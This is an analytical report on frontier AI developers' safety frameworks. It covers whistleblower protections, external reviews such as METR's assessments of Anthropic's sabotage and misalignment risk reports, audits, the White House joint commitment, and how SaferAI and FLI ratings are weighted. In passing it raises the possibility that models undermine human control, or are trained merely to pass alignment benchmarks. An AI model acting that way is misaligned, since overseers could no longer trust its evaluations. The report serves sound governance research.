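Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company is following its framework, for example whether a team skipped a test or changed a threshold after seeing the results. But the company can easily silence them, since it pays them and may have asked them to sign agreements not to criticize it.

Anthropic has the most detailed protection, and has strengthened it. Under version 2.2 of its policy, staff could report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approved the decisions staff might complain about. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those Anthropic finds unsubstantiated, so managers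 can't keep a complaint from the board by dismissing it.

Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation for people who report breaches, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These changes gave staff better ways to report breaches, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in the same year, and the policy now contains fewer firm commitments.

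The other companies offer much less in their frameworks:

- **G42** (2025) lets employees report breaches anonymously and promises to address the reports promptly.
- **Microsoft** (2025) extends its existing channels to cover the framework, with anonymity and protection from retaliation.
- **xAI** (August 2025) commits to protecting whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies about an imminent threat to the public.
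- **OpenAI** (April 2025) tracks and investigates reports under a separate Raising Concerns Policy. Staff can also ask for summaries of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations. The framework itself has no promise against retaliation.
- **Google DeepMind and Meta** (2025) mention neither a reporting channel nor protection from retaliation.

xAI's provision is unusual because it covers reports to someone outside the company. An internal channel is of little use if the people at the top made the decision that worries the employee. But xAI mentions only imminent threats, and an employee who thinks the company has quietly weakened its tests may not be able to show that anything is imminent.

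### Do corporate controls fill the gaps?

A defender of Google DeepMind, Meta or Amazon could reply that large companies already have internal auditors, board committees, compliance departments and whistleblower hotlines, and don't need to describe them all again in a document about AI. Google DeepMind makes a similar point when it describes its framework as a complement to Google's existing practices for responsible AI. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with fewer public commitments might have stronger internal governance.

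The reply is plausible, but Microsoft's example weakens it. Size can explain why a company has controls outside its framework, but not why the framework doesn't mention them. Microsoft is as large as the others and has the same kinds of controls, and it needed only short passages to connect them to its framework. It scored more than twice as high as Google DeepMind.

Existing corporate controls may also be poorly suited to AI safety. Corporate auditors mostly check accounts, data protection and legal compliance. They may lack the mandate to ask whether a test for biological weapons risks was demanding enough, and the staff to judge the answer. A whistleblower hotline designed for reports of fraud might pass a complaint about a skipped safety test to someone who doesn't understand it.

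Meta's case shows that having a whistleblowing policy isn't enough. Its 2025 framework had no reporting channel, but the company has a separate whistleblowing policy, which the Future of Life Institute considers reasonable. However, the institute also found that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

Several kinds of evidence would make the reply more convincing. Google could publish the charter of the board committee or council that oversees its most capable models, which would show whether that body can stop a release. An internal audit plan that lists the framework would show that auditors examine it. Companies could also publish how many safety complaints they receive each year and what they do about them. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must assign responsibility for oversight, risk ownership and assurance,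 so the EU's AI Office may be able to see some of this evidence even if the public can't.

The best evidence would be a record of a named body objecting to a release and the company delaying or changing it as a result.

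## Commitments to outside scrutiny

An outside reviewer does not answer to the executives who want to release a model. But the company usually picks the reviewer and decides what they see, and it may control what they publish. A promise of "external review" can therefore mean anything from a conversation with an adviser to a public report that contradicts the company.

The table separates five forms of outside scrutiny and gives the usual terms of each in the voluntary frameworks.

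| Form | Do companies promise it? | Who chooses the outsider? | Access | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice on the framework | Rarely, though many take it | The company | Drafts | The company, often only as an acknowledgement |
| Testing of models | Mostly when the company thinks it appropriate | The company | The model, sometimes without safeguards | The tester, if the company allows it |
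| Testing of safeguards | Mostly when the company thinks it appropriate | The company | The model with safeguards on | The tester, if the company allows it |
| Audit of compliance | Firmly in a few frameworks | The company | Records and staff | The auditor, if the company allows it |
| Disclosure to governments or the public | Often, and partly by law | Nobody | Whatever the company releases | The company |

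Advice is the weakest of these checks. METR advised Google DeepMind and Amazon, SaferAI helped G42, and SecureBio helped xAI. Such help can improve a document, but an adviser who sees only a draft doesn't learn whether the company followed it. Advising a company can also compromise later assessments of it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so stricter rules about who may do them could bring it business, but accountants have long applied the same principle.

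### Testing models and testing safeguards

Testing a model without its refusals shows how much it could help an attacker who has bypassed them, while testing the finished product shows how hard they are to bypass. A company that allows only tests of the finished product could get a good result for a model that would be very dangerous if someone stole its weights.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for both kinds of outside testing, but only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the company involves qualified outside experts in its evaluations where appropriate. Amazon's framework describes working with specialist firms and academics to red-team its models in areas that need expert knowledge. None of the three gives outsiders a right to test a model without the company's consent.

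Companies can do more than they have promised. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company had worked with diverse outside testers. The ranking is based on what companies did, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would have to do the same for its next model.

xAI weakened its commitment. Its August 2025 framework promised less outside testing of safeguards than the February draft had. This mattered more at xAI than it would have elsewhere, because outsiders couldn't rerun its private biology and chemistry test, and independent testers were the obvious way to check the result. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company revises a commitment without a change log or a justification, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

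Outside testers need more than access to produce informative results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports some cautions from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer. Reviewers need expertise in the system they are testing, and if each uses a different method, nobody can compare their results. Reproducing a test may also require the model's weights. A tester who examines only the model inside an agent can miss the effect of the surrounding software, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The frameworks mostly promise "external" testing without addressing these issues.

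### What an audit of procedure can show

Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 frameworks on external audit. G42 got 90 percent for promising annual audits, Anthropic got 75, OpenAI 50 and Cohere 25. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got 10 percent each. Cohere scored higher than Google DeepMind even though its framework has the fewest elements in METR's count.

These scores reward a promise to allow an audit, and auditors usually check whether the company followed its own framework. Suppose a framework requires a biological test before every release, with the results sent to a named executive. If the auditor finds a dated test report and the executive's signature, the company passes, even if the test was too easy to reveal a dangerous ability.

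A vague framework is also easier to comply with. xAI, for example, currently promises to make "an overall judgment" of the evidence, and it is hard to see how it could fail an audit of that promise if it makes any judgment at all. An audit of procedure is still useful because it can catch a company breaking its own rules, but it provides little evidence about whether the risk is low.

Outsiders could instead judge the evidence itself, which is harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verifying is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Financial auditors have rules for what counts as revenue, but no comparable rules exist yet for loss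 of control.

According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Google's policy proposals call for annual audits by established audit firms, which would at first look mainly at whether a company had followed its own stated process. That is a practical place to start, but such an audit would reward a company for setting itself an undemanding process unless somebody else judged the process too.

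Stelling and colleagues also looked for a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings. All twelve companies, including G42, scored zero, so a damning report by an expert auditor with full access might never be read outside the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a Risk Report in certain circumstances. The reviewers must be free of major conflicts of interest and see a version with few or no redactions. In other cases, Anthropic can publish a report without outside review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust demands one. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits and recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta introduce audits too.

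METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. The table shows how three reviews in 2026 differed.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
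| May | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Not described in the summary | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 20 | Misalignment, August report | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, and did neither | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 5 | Automated research, August report | A private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

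The May review found problems that a check on procedure could have missed. Anthropic had argued in its Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic published the report without looking at the survey.

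METR had less access for its October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than public evidence suggested. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

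To its credit, Anthropic allowed the publication of a fairly harsh review that it could have blocked. But one published review is weak evidence that it would allow a more damaging one, because a company with a veto could publish every review it found tolerable and still block the one with the most important findings.

Anthropic has since given up the veto. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about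 model architectures as examples of these categories. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

In its first high-access work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR also describes a right to redact "any non-public information", which is broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. The right and the categories may belong to different agreements, and METR did have the right to disclose which findings depended on redacted material.

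Because of the redactions, readers must rely more on METR's judgment than on evidence they can assess. Cotra warns about this, since other researchers can't build safety standards on judgments whose basis they can't see. A trustworthy reviewer with access is still much better than a company's word. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputed whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's own early-warning threshold. No outsider could have argued that with any confidence from the public evidence.

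### How independent is METR?

Anthropic writes that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR falls well short of what the law requires of an accountant. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

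METR's record partly answers the first point, since it criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and again in October. Few people also understand frontier models well and have no friends at the companies that build them. But METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks, so under Desai's principle, its assessments of whether a framework is working deserve some caution, even if METR has no financial interest in the answer.

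Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR has less authority than they do. A bank can't send its examiners home, and their regulator can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. METR's access also rests on an announcement made three months after version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic could end that access without revising the policy.

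Anthropic seems to recognize some of this. It aims to propose ways for governments to support evaluators of this kind by December 15, including who should pay them and how to keep them independent. Pielemeier and colleagues found that, of five large developers, Anthropic had the most detailed proposals for keeping evaluators independent, including assigning them to companies at random. Random assignment would prevent a company from choosing a lenient evaluator, but only if there were several competent ones to draw from. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

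### Disclosure to governments and the public

Anyone can look for mistakes in what a company publishes, not just selected reviewers, but the company still chooses the evidence. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for deploying a model, with redactions where necessary. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. Anthropic's Risk Reports go further because they set out an argument about overall risk, which gives critics more to dispute than a list of scores would.

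Developers can give governments information that would be dangerous to publish. In its 2025 texts, Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" inform the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google DeepMind itself would decide whether a model met those conditions before any official heard of the problem, and "aim to" does not firmly commit it to inform them even then.

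California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the wider approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. Verification depends on government staff and expertise, and the report says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

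### The White House joint commitment

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name used by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

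1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
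4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism and creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

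The third layer tests whether controls work, which is better than checking whether staff followed a procedure. It also requires much more of Google, Meta and xAI than their 2025 frameworks did, judging by their 10 percent scores for external audit. But Desai notes that the agreement doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and neither Duball nor Mascellino mentions any duty to publish them.

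No signatory is known to have revised its voluntary framework to match the agreement. The current texts from Anthropic and OpenAI predate it, as do the latest known versions from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The clearest change so far is in Anthropic's practice, since it cited the agreement when it announced METR's new access. OpenAI has been planning a revision since August, before it signed, and wants state laws to require independent audits. Meta has more to change, because Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits in its main policy statement, although Mark Zuckerberg signed the agreement and told reporters it was "a start".

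Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though this doesn't show that they oppose outside assessment. Microsoft's 2023 policy blueprint would have tied outside testing to a government license for the most capable models. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on December 4 that Microsoft had since joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "human-centred" AI development. The article does not name Amazon, but its list of signatories is incomplete.

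Both companies did sign an earlier White House pledge, in July 2023, along with Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The signatories committed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", including for biological and cyber risks. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the pledge didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

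## How comparative ratings are made

Few outsiders see a company's models or records, so most comparisons rely on what companies publish. METR's count records only whether a framework contains an element. Raters also judge how well the framework handles it, so they have to choose criteria, weight them, and interpret every text against them.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI has produced the most detailed rating of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in all. The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

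- *Risk identification* covers which dangers a company looks for and how it models them.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk it will accept and which test results call for which safeguards.
- *Risk treatment* covers the safeguards themselves and the checks that they keep working.
- *Risk governance* covers who decides, who objects and who audits.

Each score takes one of seven values.

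| Score | What the framework does |
|---|---|
| 0% | Doesn't mention the practice |
| 10% | Barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | Partly addresses it, with few details |
| 50% | Addresses it moderately well, with important gaps |
| 75% | Gives substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Gives comprehensive detail |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the bottom of the scale because the researchers wanted to separate a bare mention from no mention. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

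The criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers call them aspirational. One criterion is a risk tolerance stated entirely in numbers, such as a chance below 1 percent per year of more than $500 million in damage. All twelve companies scored zero on it. A total of 34 percent is therefore relative to these aspirational criteria, not to what a company's competitors have done.

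SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also considered system cards and research papers. The later study covers only frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and could gain an advantage from volume alone. A research paper may also describe something a company did once and then dropped. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but gets no credit for it because the practice wasn't in its framework.

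One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four dimensions, and a second did it for governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. This makes it likely that the same phrase gets the same score wherever it appears. But because the reviewers checked existing scores rather than scoring the texts themselves, they may have stayed close to the first researcher's view. Stelling and colleagues say they continued until disagreements were minimal, but do not say how many there were to begin with. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, more than 100,000 words in total, so a company that disputes a score can point to the passage behind it.

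### One criterion, from text to total

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has a way to act on new risks that it discovers after releasing a model. Under SaferAI's checklist, such a discovery should lead to further risk modelling, and perhaps to changes in several existing risk models.

In its 2025 framework, Meta allowed for entirely new risk domains and promised new tests for whatever its expert workshops identified. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75 percent, the highest score on this criterion. They did not give it full marks because Meta's process would start only once a model could carry out a threat scenario from end to end, and a model can be harmful well before that. Ten of the other companies scored 0 or 10 percent.

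That 75 percent has very little effect on Meta's total. The criterion is half of a small group on new risks, the group is a tenth of the score for monitoring, monitoring is half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the whole:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.00625

The criterion therefore counts for about 0.6 percent of the total and adds less than half a point to Meta's overall score of 21. If the researchers had given Meta 50 percent on it instead, Meta's overall score would have been about 0.16 of a point lower.

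Some other criteria count for much more. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 5 percent of the total, eight times as much, and a policy of halting when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25 percent. But a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, which no company made, is worth less than 0.2 percent. The researchers set these weights by their own judgment of what matters for managing risk.

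### SaferAI's results

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
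| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well ahead of everyone else. Google DeepMind comes fifth, close to Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some companies also score unevenly across categories, which the totals don't show. For example, xAI scores above the median on identifying and analyzing risks but gets 5 percent for treating them.

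G42's third place calls for the same caution as its governance score. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and SaferAI may have recommended the provisions that score well under its own criteria.

The scores are also out of date for several companies. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy, which the version 3 series replaced in February 2026. Only one of the 780 scores is 100 percent, and Anthropic earned it for a testing schedule that it has since replaced. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers rescored the affected criteria but left at least one outdated passage in the text. Their summary of Google DeepMind still praises the three named safety councils that version 3.0 removed, although the scores reflect the removal.

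To see what the industry could already manage, the researchers took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined these using the same weights. This imaginary framework scores 54 percent, three times the median, and they call the figure the "peer ceiling". (The paper's abstract gives 51 percent, apparently because its summary uses OpenAI's own 28 percent for risk analysis in place of the ceiling of 39.)

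The peer ceiling, which takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, is good evidence that most companies could promise more than they do, since at least one company has already promised each item. But it probably overstates how much they would gain by copying each other, because choosing the highest scores also selects the most generous judgments, and a provision that suits G42 may not suit OpenAI.

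On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers considered most capable: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Half of the 16 are in governance. Nvidia leads on incident procedures because of its safety drills, and Amazon leads on describing security measures. Cohere, which ranks last overall, has the best score for prioritizing risks by severity and likelihood. Some of these leads mean very little, because the best score on three of the 16 criteria is 10 percent.

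### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute asks experts for an overall judgment instead of adding up dozens of small scores. Its Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks.

The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by whether they were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The index therefore includes Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, none of which has published a framework. Meta and xAI are the only later adopters it grades. It leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, all of which have published frameworks.

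Institute staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent it to seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Reviewers graded the domains they knew about, from A+ to F, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether everyone chose C or the panel split between B and D.

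| Developer | Framework grade | Overall grade | Main points about the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | The most detailed definitions, thresholds and threat models, but a retreat on pausing |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Leadership can override its safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Sound use of RAND's security levels, but no clear decision-maker |
| Meta | C- | D+ | Strong threat modelling, but inadequate on chemical and biological risks |
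| xAI | D | F | Some useful threat modelling, but no defined decision-maker or audit |

(The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its score of 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 for that grade. Anthropic's 2.66 similarly fell just short of a B-.)

A panel can respond to something that a fixed checklist would miss. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which is a judgment about Anthropic's influence as well as the text of its framework. Anthropic still came first, but outsiders can't retrace how such a judgment affected the grade.

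The framework grades also depend on more than the frameworks themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, only one step below xAI, without having a framework. Reviewers gave them a little credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing safety commitments. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

The panel's grades and SaferAI's scores aren't independent. In the framework domain, the institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers assigned the grades. If SaferAI overlooked a passage, the panel could easily have overlooked it too, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

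The index appeared after Anthropic's version 3.0, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's replacement framework, so it is a better guide than the study to those companies' current promises. It predates xAI's framework of June 30, so xAI's D is for a text no longer in force, and it does not cover Microsoft's February revision. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the study's scores are no longer SaferAI's latest.

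### A rubric that asks whether the framework would work

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed seven criteria for grading the frameworks, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them. Only four companies had published frameworks at the time.

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
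| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty and failed safeguards? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to meet them? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the staff responsible have enough resources and autonomy? |
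| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework and how the company applies it? |

Credibility is the criterion that differs most from anything in SaferAI's study. A framework could describe its thresholds, safeguards and committees in detail but set the thresholds too high to prevent a disaster, and SaferAI's scores wouldn't reflect that. Alaga and colleagues would have the grader look for a plausible explanation of how the company's tests and safeguards would reduce risk, with evidence for each step. They admit that such evidence often doesn't exist yet.

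Some criteria conflict. For example, an easy promise scores well on feasibility but may score lower on credibility than a demanding one. Graders also can't judge staff autonomy or resources from a framework alone, since a company can promise them without providing them.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric:

- In a *survey*, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion from A to F and give reasons.
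- In a *Delphi study*, experts grade separately, see a summary of one another's reasoning, discuss it in a workshop, and may then change their grades.
- In an *audit*, a third party grades the company with access to confidential documents and key staff.

Of the three methods, a survey is the cheapest. A Delphi study can bring out arguments that a lone grader missed, though participants may defer to the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. An audit should best show whether a company can and will keep its promises, but it needs the company's cooperation. The institute's panel of seven graders is closest to a survey.

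The rubric's published grades cover only five hypothetical frameworks, so they don't rank real companies. The paper also advises against giving a single overall grade. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would be bad, but its average grade would look respectable.

For anyone who insists on a single number, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three categories. Suppose one framework scores 0.1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for both adherence and assurance, while another scores 0.5 on all three. The first has the higher average (0.63 against 0.5), but the second has the higher product (0.125 against 0.081). This reflects the fact that strong adherence and assurance can't make up for a plan that wouldn't work.

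Their formula also gives each category a weight, but it multiplies all the scores and weights together. The weights therefore change every framework's total by the same factor and don't affect the ranking. Someone who wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to raise its score to a power instead.

### Rating what companies do

Stelling and colleagues take each framework's text at face value when scoring it, so a framework can score well even if the company ignores it. As an example of a company not following its framework, they cite xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card.

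AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, rates companies on their work to avert catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas their own study put Meta a point ahead. They attribute the difference to what each rating counts. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on words like "may". Broader ratings also give credit for safety research and model cards.

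In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested conduct more systematically by scoring the 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 White House pledge. They divided its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

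Even with only two possible answers, careful readers of the same material disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of this disagreement on vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

The table sets their results beside the ratings of frameworks for the companies that appear in more than one.

| Developer | SaferAI, framework (2025 texts) | Future of Life Institute, framework (2026) | White House pledge (to end of 2024) |
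|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 80% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | 73% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 67% |
| Amazon | 18% | – | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | – | 43% |
| xAI | 16% | D | – |

The pledge scores are higher partly because the test is easier. A company gets full marks on an indicator for meeting a minimum that might earn only 25 percent from SaferAI. Companies that made no models for generating audio or images also automatically passed the four indicators on marking such content, which are together worth 13 percentage points.

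Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps without deducting points for bad ones. Meta received its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The Future of Life Institute judges conduct more harshly, and its reviewers counted Meta's treatment of dissenting staff against the company.

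The ratings also reflect disclosure, not just conduct, because the researchers could see only what companies chose to disclose. For protecting model weights, for example, eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, and the average was 17 percent. (The body of the paper gives 22.9, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7.) By the end of 2025, METR had found measures to protect weights in the frameworks of those three companies. They may have improved their security in the meantime, or they may only have started writing about it.

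## How far rankings depend on the method

SaferAI puts Anthropic's framework one point ahead of OpenAI's, and Meta's one point ahead of Google DeepMind's. Both leads depend on how the four dimensions are weighted. Stelling and colleagues published a score for each dimension, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with other weights. SaferAI did not make the calculations that follow.

### Changing the weights

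SaferAI weights the categories equally in its own totals. The calculations below list each company's scores for governance, risk treatment, analysis and evaluation, and identification, in that order.

| Weights | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | (15 + 20 + 27 + 23) / 4 = 21.25 | (12 + 27 + 21 + 22) / 4 = 20.5 |
| Without governance | (20 + 27 + 23) / 3 = 23.3 | (27 + 21 + 22) / 3 = 23.3 |
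| Risk treatment counted twice | (15 + 2 × 20 + 27 + 23) / 5 = 21.0 | (12 + 2 × 27 + 21 + 22) / 5 = 21.8 |

All three choices are defensible. Someone who cares most about safeguards could count risk treatment twice, and someone who thinks large companies keep most of their governance outside the framework could leave governance out. If the other three dimensions have equal weights, Google DeepMind ranks first once risk treatment makes up more than 32 percent of the total weight.

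The next table covers all twelve companies. Its last column gives each company's best and worst rank under nine sets of weights: equal weights, each dimension left out in turn, and each dimension counted twice in turn.

| Developer | Equal weights | Without governance | Without risk treatment | Risk treatment twice | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25 | 29.3 | 32.0 | 35.6 | 1–2 |
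| OpenAI | 33.25 | 32.7 | 31.7 | 34.2 | 1–2 |
| G42 | 24.25 | 19.7 | 24.3 | 24.2 | 3–5 |
| Meta | 21.25 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 3–6 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 21.8 | 3–6 |
| Microsoft | 18.25 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 20.2 | 4–9 |
| Amazon | 17.75 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 6–7 |
| xAI | 16.0 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 13.8 | 5–9 |
| Nvidia | 15.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 7–9 |
| Magic | 11.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 10–11 |
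| Naver | 10.0 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 10–12 |
| Cohere | 7.75 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11–12 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance, where it scores 49 to OpenAI's 35. Without that dimension, OpenAI leads by more than three points. With equal weights, Microsoft leads xAI by 18.25 to 16, but only because xAI scores 5 for risk treatment. Without that dimension, xAI leads by 19.7 to 15. Microsoft can rank anywhere from fourth to ninth, so readers can infer very little about its framework from its sixth place.

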